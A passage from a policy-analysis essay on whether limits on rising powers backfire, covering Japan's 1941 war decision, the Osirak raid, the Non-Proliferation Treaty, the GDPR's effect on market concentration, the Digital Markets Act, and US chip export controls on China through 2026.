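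At the last long debate, on 1 and 2 November, the participants considered waiting even if the talks failed. Tojo outlined the arguments in *Testimony by War Minister Tojo before the International Military Tribunal*. Those in favour of waiting thought it foolhardy to fight the United States and Britain while the war in China continued, and they proposed making synthetic oil. Their opponents replied that producing enough would take four to seven years, while the navy and air forces would have to stop operating within two years. The conference chose to negotiate and prepare for war at the same time. Tojo was on trial for his life when he testified, so he had a strong motive to make war look unavoidable, but the statements from September and October contain the same reasoning about fuel and time.

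Navy Minister Shimada Shigetarō was less certain. On 1 November he told his colleagues that the navy had a very good chance in the early battles but could not be confident of victory if the war went into a third year. He thought negotiating was risky too, because Japan would fight at a great disadvantage if the talks failed later. Four days later the army chief of staff, Sugiyama Hajime, argued that each day of delay made Japan's position worse.

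This matches the preventive-bid condition from the two-period example in one respect, because Japan's leaders expected a large and lasting fall in their chances and thought the American terms wouldn't make up for it. They didn't think their chances were good even in 1941, so how long they expected the decline to last mattered more than their strength at the time.

The records are limited as evidence, though. Nagano stressed that he was assuming war could not be avoided, and most of the military papers explain why Japan should fight in December rather than March. They say much less about whether Japan should fight at all, which depended on the terms for peace. The United States wanted Japan to withdraw from both China and Indochina, and most Japanese leaders saw this as giving up Japan's place among the great powers.

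A smaller bargain was possible for a few days. On 20 November Japan offered to leave southern Indochina in return for oil and American help in obtaining supplies from the Dutch East Indies. American officials drafted a temporary agreement in reply. According to the army historian Morton, in *Japan's Decision for War*, General Leonard Gerow supported the idea because even a temporary peace would allow the United States to complete its defences in the Philippines. Japanese officials had suspected that motive in their October review. A six-month truce would have helped the United States more, because its fleet was growing, so it is hard to see how the truce could have lasted unless it included enough oil to stop the drain on Japan's reserves. Secretary of State Cordell Hull dropped the draft after China protested, and again demanded full withdrawal.

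### Was Japan already on its way?

The main argument against blaming the embargo is that Japan had planned to expand long before it. In 1936 the government adopted a programme that called for a firm position on the Asian mainland and expansion into Southeast Asia, peacefully if possible. Japan invaded China the next year. In December 1940 the army ordered three divisions to train for the tropics, and by January 1941 Japanese pilots were photographing the coasts of Malaya and the Philippines. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, the commander of the Combined Fleet, was already working on his plan to attack Pearl Harbor. All of this happened at least six months before the asset freeze.

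Japan also decided to send troops into southern Indochina before Roosevelt froze its assets, and the freeze was a response to that advance. An imperial conference settled the details on 2 July 1941, according to *The 5th Imperial Conference* from JACAR, Japan's official archive of historical records. Morton quotes the resolution that the possibility of war with Britain and America would not deter Japan. Prologue Magazine, published by the US National Archives, rejects the claim that the freeze and Hull's November proposal account for Tokyo's decision to go to war.

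Still, Japan could train its army for the tropics without having decided to fight the United States. ibiblio's *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy* describes strong hopes in Japan of getting oil from the Dutch East Indies peacefully, and reports that by March 1941 the naval staff had only an extremely rough study of a war with the United States and Britain. The army and navy did not agree on a joint strategy until mid-August, three weeks after the freeze. The sharp American reaction had surprised them, and Nagano first advised dropping the alliance with Germany and coming to terms with Washington. *Japanese Strategy in the First Phase of the Pacific War* reports that Japan even began the war without a complete war plan.

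The embargo made the southern oil fields an urgent target and gave Japan a deadline for taking them, but it probably did not cause Japan's bid for an Asian empire. Japan attacked the United States because its planners thought they could not take the Dutch and British colonies with American forces in the Philippines on their flank. Without the embargo, Japan might well have moved south later, or it might have kept pressuring the Dutch.

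Even a few months' delay could have changed the decision. In the October review, Japan's leaders expected Germany to defeat the Soviet Union. By the time Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December, the German advance on Moscow had stalled and a Soviet counterattack had begun. A Japanese cabinet meeting in March 1942 would have known that Germany was in trouble, although it would also have had less oil.

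### A bid that failed

Yamamoto warned Konoe in 1940 that he could "run wild" for six months or a year but had no confidence in a longer war. He was right. Japan conquered Malaya, the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies within about half a year, and for a while it controlled most of the western Pacific and more oil than the embargo had cut off. The attack on Pearl Harbor sank five battleships, but the United States later raised and recommissioned three. Zimm calculates that by the second half of 1942 the American navy could have sent fifteen battleships against eleven Japanese ones. Japan surrendered in 1945 and lost its whole empire.

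Judged by Japan's share of power in the western Pacific, the constraint had backfired by early 1942, but by 1945 it had reduced that share. It provoked an attempt at dominance, and millions of people died in the war that followed, but Japan's dominance did not last, and the United States became the dominant naval power in the Pacific. The war can explain only part of that change, because the US fleet would have outgrown Japan's even without it, as Japan had forecast.

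A limit can make an actor more likely to attempt dominance but less likely to achieve it. Suppose an actor has a 20 percent chance of making an attempt, and attempts succeed half the time. Its chance of becoming dominant this way is 10 percent. If a limit makes the attempt certain but reduces its chance of success to 5 percent, dominance becomes half as likely, although the attempt is five times as likely. Whether the limit is worth imposing depends on how much damage a failed attempt does.

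A limit can reduce that chance of success more when the contest lasts longer. Louis-Napoleon took Paris in a morning, after which the end of his term no longer mattered. Japan struck before its fuel ran out and before most of the new American ships were afloat, but it could not finish the war before those ships arrived.

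## The bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in June 1981 because it feared that Iraq would build a nuclear bomb, which would have made Iraq much stronger than most of its neighbours. Iraq responded with a secret weapons programme far larger than its earlier effort. Whether the raid backfired depends largely on what Iraq could have done with the reactor while French engineers and international inspectors were watching.

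### The reactor and its supervisors

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms when uranium sits in a running reactor, or highly enriched uranium, which has far more of the isotope uranium-235 than the natural 0.7 percent. Iraq first asked France for a gas-graphite reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, according to *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005). France instead agreed in 1975 to supply a 70-megawatt research reactor that sat in a pool of ordinary water and was much less suitable for making plutonium. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon".

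Even the most sophisticated bomb design needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium. The table uses estimates collected by Reiter to show how long the reactor would have taken to make that much if nobody had interfered.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |

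But Iraq could not have run the reactor unobserved. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would have visited every two to four weeks. French staff were to manage the reactor until 1989, and France had promised to withhold fuel if it found misuse, according to the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. To make plutonium for one bomb, Iraqi technicians would have had to move radioactive uranium rods in and out of the pool about 1,200 times without the French noticing.

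The supervision had gaps, though. Iraq and the IAEA had not yet agreed on detailed inspection rules, including those for cameras, because the reactor was not yet running. Iraq had also kept inspectors out for a few months in 1980 after an Iranian air raid. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed on site with access to the fuel, and that the IAEA later accounted for all of it. After 1989 Iraq could have run the reactor without French managers, but it would still have needed French fuel.

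### Israel's decision

Israel's leaders knew how a country could hide a nuclear weapons programme behind a reactor, because Israel had done so at Dimona. Iraq had sent hundreds of tanks against Israel in the 1973 war and later sheltered Palestinian guerrillas. After France refused to cancel its sale of the reactor to Iraq, saboteurs damaged the reactor's core in a French warehouse in April 1979. Israeli agents may also have killed three scientists who worked on the project.

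Prime Minister Menachem Begin wanted to strike before the reactor started, because bombing it later might release radioactive material. Israeli military intelligence expected it to start between July and November 1981, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak*. Begin therefore faced his own deadline, after which an attack would be much harder to justify. At a cabinet meeting in October 1980, he overruled those who doubted that Iraq could build a bomb or that a raid would succeed, including his deputy and the head of military intelligence.

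On 7 June 1981 eight F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fields in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*.

### The secret programme

*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), the main study of what happened next, draws on new Iraqi sources, including interviews with the scientists. Fields quotes Braut-Hegghammer's description of Iraq's pursuit of a weapon before the raid as "both directionless and disorganized". Iraq had no consistent political direction and no facilities outside the inspectors' view, and its leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, was under arrest.

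In September 1981 Saddam put Jafar back to work. By Jafar's account, Saddam told him that Iraq would secretly build a nuclear weapon to deter Israel. Braut-Hegghammer, quoted in Media Matters' *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome To Justify Pre-Emptive Strike Against Iran's Nuclear* (2011), describes the new programme as having its own organisation and staff, ample funding and a clear mandate from Saddam. Jafar persuaded Saddam to keep Iraq in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that inspectors could confirm the loss of the reactor while Iraq worked on the weapon elsewhere.

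After the raid, Iraq substituted uranium enrichment at secret sites for a reactor that foreigners supervised. It tried centrifuges, which separate isotopes by spinning uranium gas very fast, and machines that separate them with magnetic fields. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. She thinks Iraq's stronger commitment to building a weapon mattered more than the harder route, and judges that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability ten years later.

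Reiter says Iraq's nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion afterwards. These figures come from Jafar's memoir and from Khidhir Hamza, another Iraqi scientist, whom several former colleagues and inspectors accuse of exaggerating. The figures also don't show how much of the growth came soon after the raid. Iraq added a crash programme after its August 1990 invasion of Kuwait, which had nothing to do with Osirak.

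According to the official American report on Iraq's weapons, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), Iraq turned to a more clandestine enrichment programme in the mid-1980s because of both the raid and its failure to replace the reactor. Saddam might have spent less on enrichment if France had rebuilt Osirak, so France's refusal probably explains part of this shift.

Some evidence also suggests that Iraq had a weapons programme before the raid. According to Hamza, Saddam ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a bomb. Gsponer (2001), in *Iraq's calutrons*, recalls concluding in 1979 that Iraq had chosen magnetic separation. If they are right, the raid enlarged an existing project. But Hamza's reliability is disputed, and Gsponer wrote his report in 1995, after inspectors had found the equipment.

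### The case for the raid

Defenders of the raid argue that it bought time. Reiter considers the researcher Jeremy Tamsett's version of this argument the best. Tamsett thinks enrichment posed problems that Iraq could not solve, whereas the reactor would have given it plutonium. The raid also made suppliers more cautious. *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) reports, for example, that France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme afterwards. In 1991 the United States and its allies defeated Iraq, and inspectors dismantled the programme before it had produced a weapon.

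By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000. Jafar thought these could yield enough uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994, while the former inspector David Albright estimated enough for two by 1995. Iraq estimated that a reactor that started in late 1981 could have made 5 kilograms of plutonium by mid-1984. The raid therefore delayed Iraq's first bomb's worth of material by about a decade, assuming Iraq would have evaded supervision of the reactor. If it had not, the reactor would not have given Iraq a bomb.

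The outcome of the 1991 war counts in the raid's favour only if Iraq would otherwise have had a bomb by then. Reiter thinks this unlikely even if Iraq had obtained the plutonium, because its scientists had not yet solved several problems of bomb design. Tamsett could reply that they might have worked on those problems sooner if they already had the material, but they would have had a much smaller staff.

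To show that the raid helped, its defenders need evidence either that Iraq had a workable plan for getting plutonium past the French or that Saddam would have started a large secret programme anyway. In the second case, the raid destroyed a reactor without adding to his ambition. The raid's critics need records showing that Saddam declined to fund such a programme before June 1981 and approved it because of the raid. Jafar's account of the meeting in September is the closest to such a record, but he published it much later. Iraq had also been at war with Iran since September 1980, which gave Saddam another reason to want a bomb.

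The raid probably brought Iraq closer to a bomb by 1990 than a supervised reactor would have done. This is less certain because historians cannot rule out that Iraq would have started a secret programme without the raid. Either way, the raid left Israel as the only state in the region widely believed to have nuclear weapons.

### Other attacks on nuclear programmes

In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 and found less dramatic results. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme modestly. Wartime attacks delayed it less, often because the attackers missed their targets or didn't know where the important sites were. In 1991, for example, coalition bombers missed much of Iraq's enrichment programme.

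The peacetime result is based on only two targets, Osirak and the al-Kibar reactor in Syria, which Israel bombed in 2007. The Arms Control Association suggests that the attack on al-Kibar could end Syria's effort because North Korea had engineered the reactor and Syria lacked the scientists to rebuild it. Iraq had its own scientists. Civil war began in Syria in 2011, so it is hard to know whether the government would have tried again.

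Attackers also choose their targets, which complicates any comparison with programmes that nobody bombed. Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, found that states are more likely to attack a programme when they expect its owner to use the weapons or become more aggressive. Like governments under American sanctions, the owners of those programmes may be unusually determined, and that determination may explain their persistence after an attack as much as the attack does.

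In both peacetime cases, the target had concentrated its facilities in one place and depended on foreign suppliers. These conditions would also matter for threats to sabotage AI projects. Kreps and Fuhrmann add that successful attacks came well before the target was close to a bomb. This agrees with the bargaining model, in which it is safer to limit an actor while it is still weak. But early attacks are the hardest to justify under international law.

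### Iran since June 2025

When Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear programme for twelve days in June 2025, it was far more advanced than Iraq's had been. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Before the attacks, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. They have since lost track of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, short of the roughly 90 percent needed for a bomb.

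The inspectors were also unable to visit a new enrichment plant, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

A second war began in February 2026. In June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum, and the head of the IAEA expected inspections to go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). In September the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for breaking its obligations, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. By late November inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites,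 and in the previous quarter they had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

Iran's government argues that normal inspections are impossible while the country is under attack, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026). On 29 November its nuclear chief said the IAEA must first condemn the strikes. JNS's *Iran* reports that he also said Iran had built sites underground to protect them, not to hide them. The hard-line newspaper Kayhan (2026) reports that members of parliament have registered a bill for automatic withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

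The strikes clearly reduced Iran's known capacity to enrich uranium. It is still unclear whether they made an Iranian bomb more or less likely, because Iran's refusal to admit inspectors does not prove that it has a weapons programme. But as in Iraq after 1981, outsiders now see less of the nuclear programme than they did before the bombing. Iran is also better able to rebuild than Iraq was, because it already knows how to enrich uranium and may still have the material.

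### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, limits nuclear weapons by agreement. Members without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise not to acquire such weapons, and in return they may use civil nuclear technology. The treaty doesn't promise them military protection, but the United States guaranteed the security of allies such as Japan and West Germany, which gave them less reason to want a bomb of their own.

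President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, yet only nine have them today. This doesn't show that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty worked, because Kennedy may have been too pessimistic. Comparing members with outsiders is also weak evidence, because governments that want a bomb have a reason to stay out. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three are believed to have the bomb. South Africa dismantled its bombs before joining in 1991, so its membership followed a decision it had already made.

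The 2014 study of the deterrent effect of American sanctions is better evidence that outside pressure changed some decisions. That pressure came from Congress, not the treaty. But inspections under the treaty make it harder to hide a programme, which makes a threat of sanctions more credible.

The sale of Osirak is an example of how restraint by suppliers can work. Iraq asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, but France sold it a less suitable one, under French supervision. France had its own reasons for caution and might have refused the gas-graphite reactor even without the treaty. The limits reduced what Iraq could do without giving Saddam a new motive for a secret programme, whereas the bombing seems to have given him one.

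Inspectors looked mainly at what governments declared, which is why Iraq could stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty for ten years while it enriched uranium in secret. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty probably did restrain some states that depended on foreign suppliers or feared sanctions, but nobody can say how many of the other members would have gone without a bomb anyway. It also let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their weapons, so to the extent that it prevented others from getting the bomb, it preserved the dominance of those five.

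## European data protection law and the largest platforms

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It applies the same basic requirements to a local newspaper's website and to Google, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty has different rules for the five recognised nuclear powers and its other members. Within days of the GDPR taking effect, websites had dropped many of their technology suppliers, but Google lost proportionally less of this business than its rivals did.

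### A privacy law

The GDPR protects the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the company that handles the data is based. Personal data includes a person's name, the internet address of their device, and the identifier in a cookie, a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. A company needs a legal basis to collect, use or share such data, and may process no more than it needs. People can ask to see, correct, delete or transfer their data.

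Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) explain in *Privacy & market concentration* that the law allows six legal bases for processing personal data, but that regulators consider consent the most appropriate one for websites and their suppliers. Visitors must opt in, and the consent request must list the purposes and every outside company that will process the data.

Before the GDPR, maximum fines under national laws ranged from €12,000 to €600,000, according to Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*. The GDPR raised the maximum to €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

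The EU adopted the GDPR to strengthen privacy and harmonise national rules. The European Commission predicted in 2012 that the law would help competition, but lawmakers did not write it as a competition law, so any increase in Google's market share was a side effect. The studies of the GDPR are useful here because they measure how unequally its burden fell on companies.

### Websites and their suppliers

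Most websites rely on outside companies to sell advertising space, count visitors or host videos. When someone opens a page, their browser contacts these suppliers' servers, so researchers can see which suppliers a website uses.

Johnson and colleagues tracked more than 27,000 websites, drawn from the 2,000 most visited in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. Their software opened each homepage through a connection that appeared to come from France and recorded every outside server the browser contacted. They scanned the sites just before the GDPR took effect and 13 more times by early December 2018.

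One week after the law took effect, the average number of suppliers per site had fallen by 15 percent, from 14.5 to 12.4. About three quarters of that drop came within days of the deadline, although the EU had passed the law two years earlier. The table shows how concentration changed on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. The sample of sites differs slightly between the scans.

| Type of supplier | Before | One week after | End of 2018 |
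|---|---|---|---|
| All suppliers | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | 367 |
| Hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | 1,862 |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | 4,093 |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | 4,103 |

The concentration index for all suppliers rose by 17 percent, though from a very low level. It is low partly because it combines very different services into one market and includes Google's services as separate suppliers. Taken together, Google's services made up 28.8 percent of all links between websites and suppliers before the GDPR and 31.9 percent a week later. Google's share rose even though it lost roughly 5 percent of its links, because all other suppliers together lost about 18 percent of theirs. Without Google and Facebook, the index would have fallen slightly, from 46 to 43.

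By the end of 2018, the average number of suppliers and the overall index had returned to their old levels. Advertising, which regulators watched most closely, was still 6 percent more concentrated than before. The recovery is hard to interpret because websites had been adding suppliers for years. At the earlier growth rate of 6 percent a year, about a fifth of the rebound would have happened anyway.

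Weak enforcement may explain some of the rest. Regulators fined no one in this industry until December 2020, when the French authority fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million over cookies. Johnson and colleagues also examined two moments when websites had reason to expect stricter enforcement. The advertising industry revised its consent system in autumn 2020, and the French regulator set a compliance deadline in spring 2021. Both times, websites used fewer suppliers and concentration rose. The effect may therefore have faded in 2018 because websites stopped worrying about fines, in which case steady enforcement would have made it last longer.

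### A larger sample and a smaller effect

Johnson and colleagues had only one scan from before the GDPR, so they could not see the earlier trend. Peukert and colleagues had a year of earlier data. They followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018, using a public archive that records the outside servers that websites contact. EU websites with EU audiences contacted 7.6 percent fewer outside domains when the law took effect. Websites outside the EU with no EU audience contacted 2.2 percent fewer, even though the GDPR does not cover them.

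Peukert and colleagues found that the concentration index rose by only 16 points, from 951 to 967, or 1.7 percent. Their index starts much higher than the one in the study by Johnson and colleagues because Peukert and colleagues counted Google as a single company, but that does not explain why the increase was smaller. If Johnson and colleagues had counted the same way, Google's share alone would have added about 190 points.

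The choice of websites and the location of the visitor are more likely reasons. About 62 percent of the websites in the larger sample were outside the law's scope. The archive also loaded every page from California, so it may have missed changes that websites made only for European visitors. The study that connected from France is better evidence of the effect on Europeans, but the larger study suggests that the worldwide effect was small.

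Google's share of visitor analytics rose by 1.4 percentage points, from 39.4 percent, and its share of advertising rose by 0.4 points, from 27.1 percent. But its share of video players fell by 1.1 points, from 75.8 percent. Its gains were mostly in services that depend on personal data, as one would expect if the GDPR caused them.

Neither study had a clean comparison group, because the GDPR also affected websites outside Europe. Peukert and colleagues used piracy websites as a partial substitute, since these already operate at the edge of the law and have little reason to worry about privacy rules. The piracy sites did not significantly change their use of suppliers, so a general change in web technology is a less likely explanation for the drop on other websites.

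### Fewer apps

A third study reports a much larger effect, on mobile apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. The number of available apps fell by about a third between late 2017 and the end of 2018. After the GDPR took effect, 47 percent fewer new apps appeared. The number that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much, so the missing apps included some that people would have wanted.

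Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) dispute that the GDPR caused the exits. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, then carried out the Play Store's first large purge of outdated apps. The store lost more than 116,000 apps in a single day, over a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law. Europe also accounted for less than 18 percent of the Play Store's revenue, so it would be surprising if a European law had removed a third of the apps.

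The fall in new apps is better evidence because it also happened in Apple's store, where a purge by Google cannot explain it. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps per quarter had fallen by about half on both stores by late 2018. The decline began before the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Developers may have been anticipating the law, since an app started in 2017 would have to comply within months, or growth may have been slowing generally after years of rapid expansion. Comparing the two stores cannot separate these explanations because the GDPR covers apps on both.

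The study also does not measure how concentrated the app market became. Fewer new apps means fewer possible challengers to the leading developers, but the leaders' share of users could have stayed the same.

### Why the same rule cost small suppliers more

Some compliance costs barely depend on the size of a business. If legal advice and a data protection officer cost €20,000 a year, they take 20 percent of the revenue of a developer who earns €100,000 and 0.02 percent of the revenue of one who earns €100 million. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the law's new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey could not reach developers who had already given up, so the true figures may be higher.

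But fixed costs probably do not explain Google's gain among website suppliers, because few suppliers left the market. Among websites with mostly European visitors, the largest supplier to disappear completely had been on only 101 sites. Websites could have kept their smaller suppliers but chose to drop them.

Under the GDPR, a website can share responsibility when a supplier misuses visitors' data, and visitors can sue the website for damages. A site with twenty suppliers can't easily inspect them all, so to avoid legal risk it may keep only the ones it thinks are safe. Peukert and colleagues suggest that large suppliers look safer because they have more resources to deal with legal challenges.

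Websites' choices are consistent with this. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival and then dropped one, 98.9 percent kept Google. Concentration rose by 19 percent among suppliers that probably handle personal data and by 6 percent among the others. But websites may also have kept Google because it earned them more money. Johnson and colleagues had no data on prices or quality, so they could not tell the two motives apart.

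Consent could also favour companies that deal with users directly. Most internet users have used a Google service, so Google can ask them once for permission that covers many of its products. Few people have heard of the smaller advertising companies, which depend on websites to ask for consent on their behalf. A website that has to list its suppliers might therefore choose a few familiar names.

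In 2018 this mechanism seems to have mattered little. Concentration rose by 25 points both on websites with a known consent tool and on those without. But most websites were not following the consent rules. In an August 2018 survey of 1,000 popular EU websites, none named its suppliers in the first consent message, and many contacted their suppliers before the visitor had agreed to anything. Consent might have had a larger effect if regulators had enforced the rules strictly.

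Peukert and colleagues describe a related advantage for companies that offer many services. A company that keeps data in-house can manage its legal risk with one internal system, but a company that passes data to a partner must inform users and may become liable for what the partner does. American manufacturers in the 1890s faced a similar difference between price agreements and mergers.

### The Digital Markets Act

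The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 imposes duties only on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. A company normally qualifies if it has at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a market value of at least €75 billion, and runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. In September 2023 the European Commission designated Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft, which had to comply from March 2024.

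Unlike the GDPR, the Digital Markets Act is explicitly meant to make it easier for competitors to enter markets. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above those of rivals in its search results, and it must let users remove most preinstalled apps. It also needs a user's consent before it combines their personal data from different services. This consent rule restricts an advantage that the GDPR left to companies with many services, which could combine data in-house. The Act places no new duties on small advertising suppliers, so it adds no compliance costs for them.

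This design avoids the unequal burden of the GDPR, but it does not guarantee that market shares will change. Most people who are shown a list of browsers on their phone may choose the one they already know. Another gatekeeper may also benefit, since iPhone owners who stop using Apple's browser may switch to Google's.

Researchers can test the Digital Markets Act's effect more easily than the GDPR's when a gatekeeper changes a product only in the EU, because they can compare EU users with users elsewhere. Suppose small browsers grow from 4 to 6 percent of use in the EU after phones start showing a list of browsers to choose from, and from 4 to 5 percent in Britain, where phones show no list. Researchers could then attribute about one percentage point of the EU growth to the Act, because the other point would have come anyway. Compliance reports and fines can show whether gatekeepers obey the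 Act, but measuring its effect on concentration requires such a comparison.

### Rules for everyone and rules for the largest

When a rule binds every company, the leader can lose business and still gain share, as Google did, if its rivals lose proportionally more. If a rule binds only the leader, its rivals should lose almost no business as a result, so the leader loses share if it loses any business.

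Rivals may still lose something, because some of them depend on the leader. An app store facing compliance costs could raise its fees for developers, including those whose apps compete with its own. A rule that applies only to the largest companies also gives a growing company a reason to stay just below the threshold, which could protect the leaders from the challenger most likely to catch up with them.

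A rule that binds only the largest companies also can't replace a general one if small companies can do serious harm. A data broker with ten employees can leak the medical records of millions of people, so a privacy law that exempted small firms would leave those people unprotected. Legislators face the same choice between general and size-based rules when they set thresholds in laws on AI developers.

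Lawmakers can instead keep the duty for everyone and make it cheaper for small firms to meet. If websites dropped small suppliers because they could not judge the legal risk of using them, regulators could inspect suppliers and certify the ones that comply. Certification would do little to help small suppliers, however, if websites kept Google because its advertising earned them more.

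## American chip export controls on China since 2022

The Digital Markets Act restricts the largest companies to give smaller ones a chance to catch up. American export controls on AI chips instead restrict Chinese developers, who are behind, and the United States, which enforces the controls, is home to the leaders. If the controls work, they increase the leading country's share of the world's AI computing power. They would backfire by helping China only if it gained more AI capability, or gained it sooner, than it would have with free access to American chips.

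### Four years of rules and reversals

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the rules cover chipmaking machines as well as chips above certain performance thresholds. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, responded with the H800, a chip for China that stayed within the limits. BIS restricted the H800 in October 2023, so Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20.

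In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies an AI chip with data at the speed it needs, to its export controls. China retaliated by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It later suspended the ban and has extended the suspension to January 2027.

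American policy moved back and forth from 2025 onward. President Biden's last major rule would have extended chip licensing to much of the world, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule. The administration restricted Nvidia's H20 chip that spring and relented in the summer. In between, Nvidia sold no H20s in China for a whole quarter, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

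In December 2025 President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much stronger chip. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists conditions including a 25 percent tariff and a cap on sales to China at half the quantity shipped to American customers. By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to a House committee report described in Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026). But the Chinese government also restricted imports, and about 600,000 H200s were soon waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

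In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his job in a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. China denies the spying. Within days BIS restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres, and Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 to China without giving a reason. Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, got his job back on 23 November. At the end of the month the January licensing rule still allowed H200 sales in principle, while the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained barred.

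### Renting and smuggling chips

The October 2023 rule barred exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it didn't mention renting, so Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips seemed free to rent time on them in foreign data centres. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of AI chips.

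The November 2026 rule is meant to stop this substitution. Anyone who knowingly ships restricted chips to a data centre needs a licence if the centre will give Chinese-owned companies more than a threshold amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that threshold at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100s, a chip that first shipped in 2022. BIS maintains that the 2023 rule had already prohibited such rentals.

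Other chips reached China illegally. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, a unit of computing power equal to that of one H100 chip, had been smuggled by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total. Trade records also suggest smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

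Renting foreign data centres and smuggling chips both weakened the controls, but they left China dependent on American technology, and the United States can still try to cut off both sources. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7 percent, according to the Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*.

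The November rule may also concentrate chip ownership. It requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, countries that the controls did not originally target. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States, so a Malaysian cloud company now has to wait for a licence that an American competitor in the same city may not need.

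### Stockpiling before the rules

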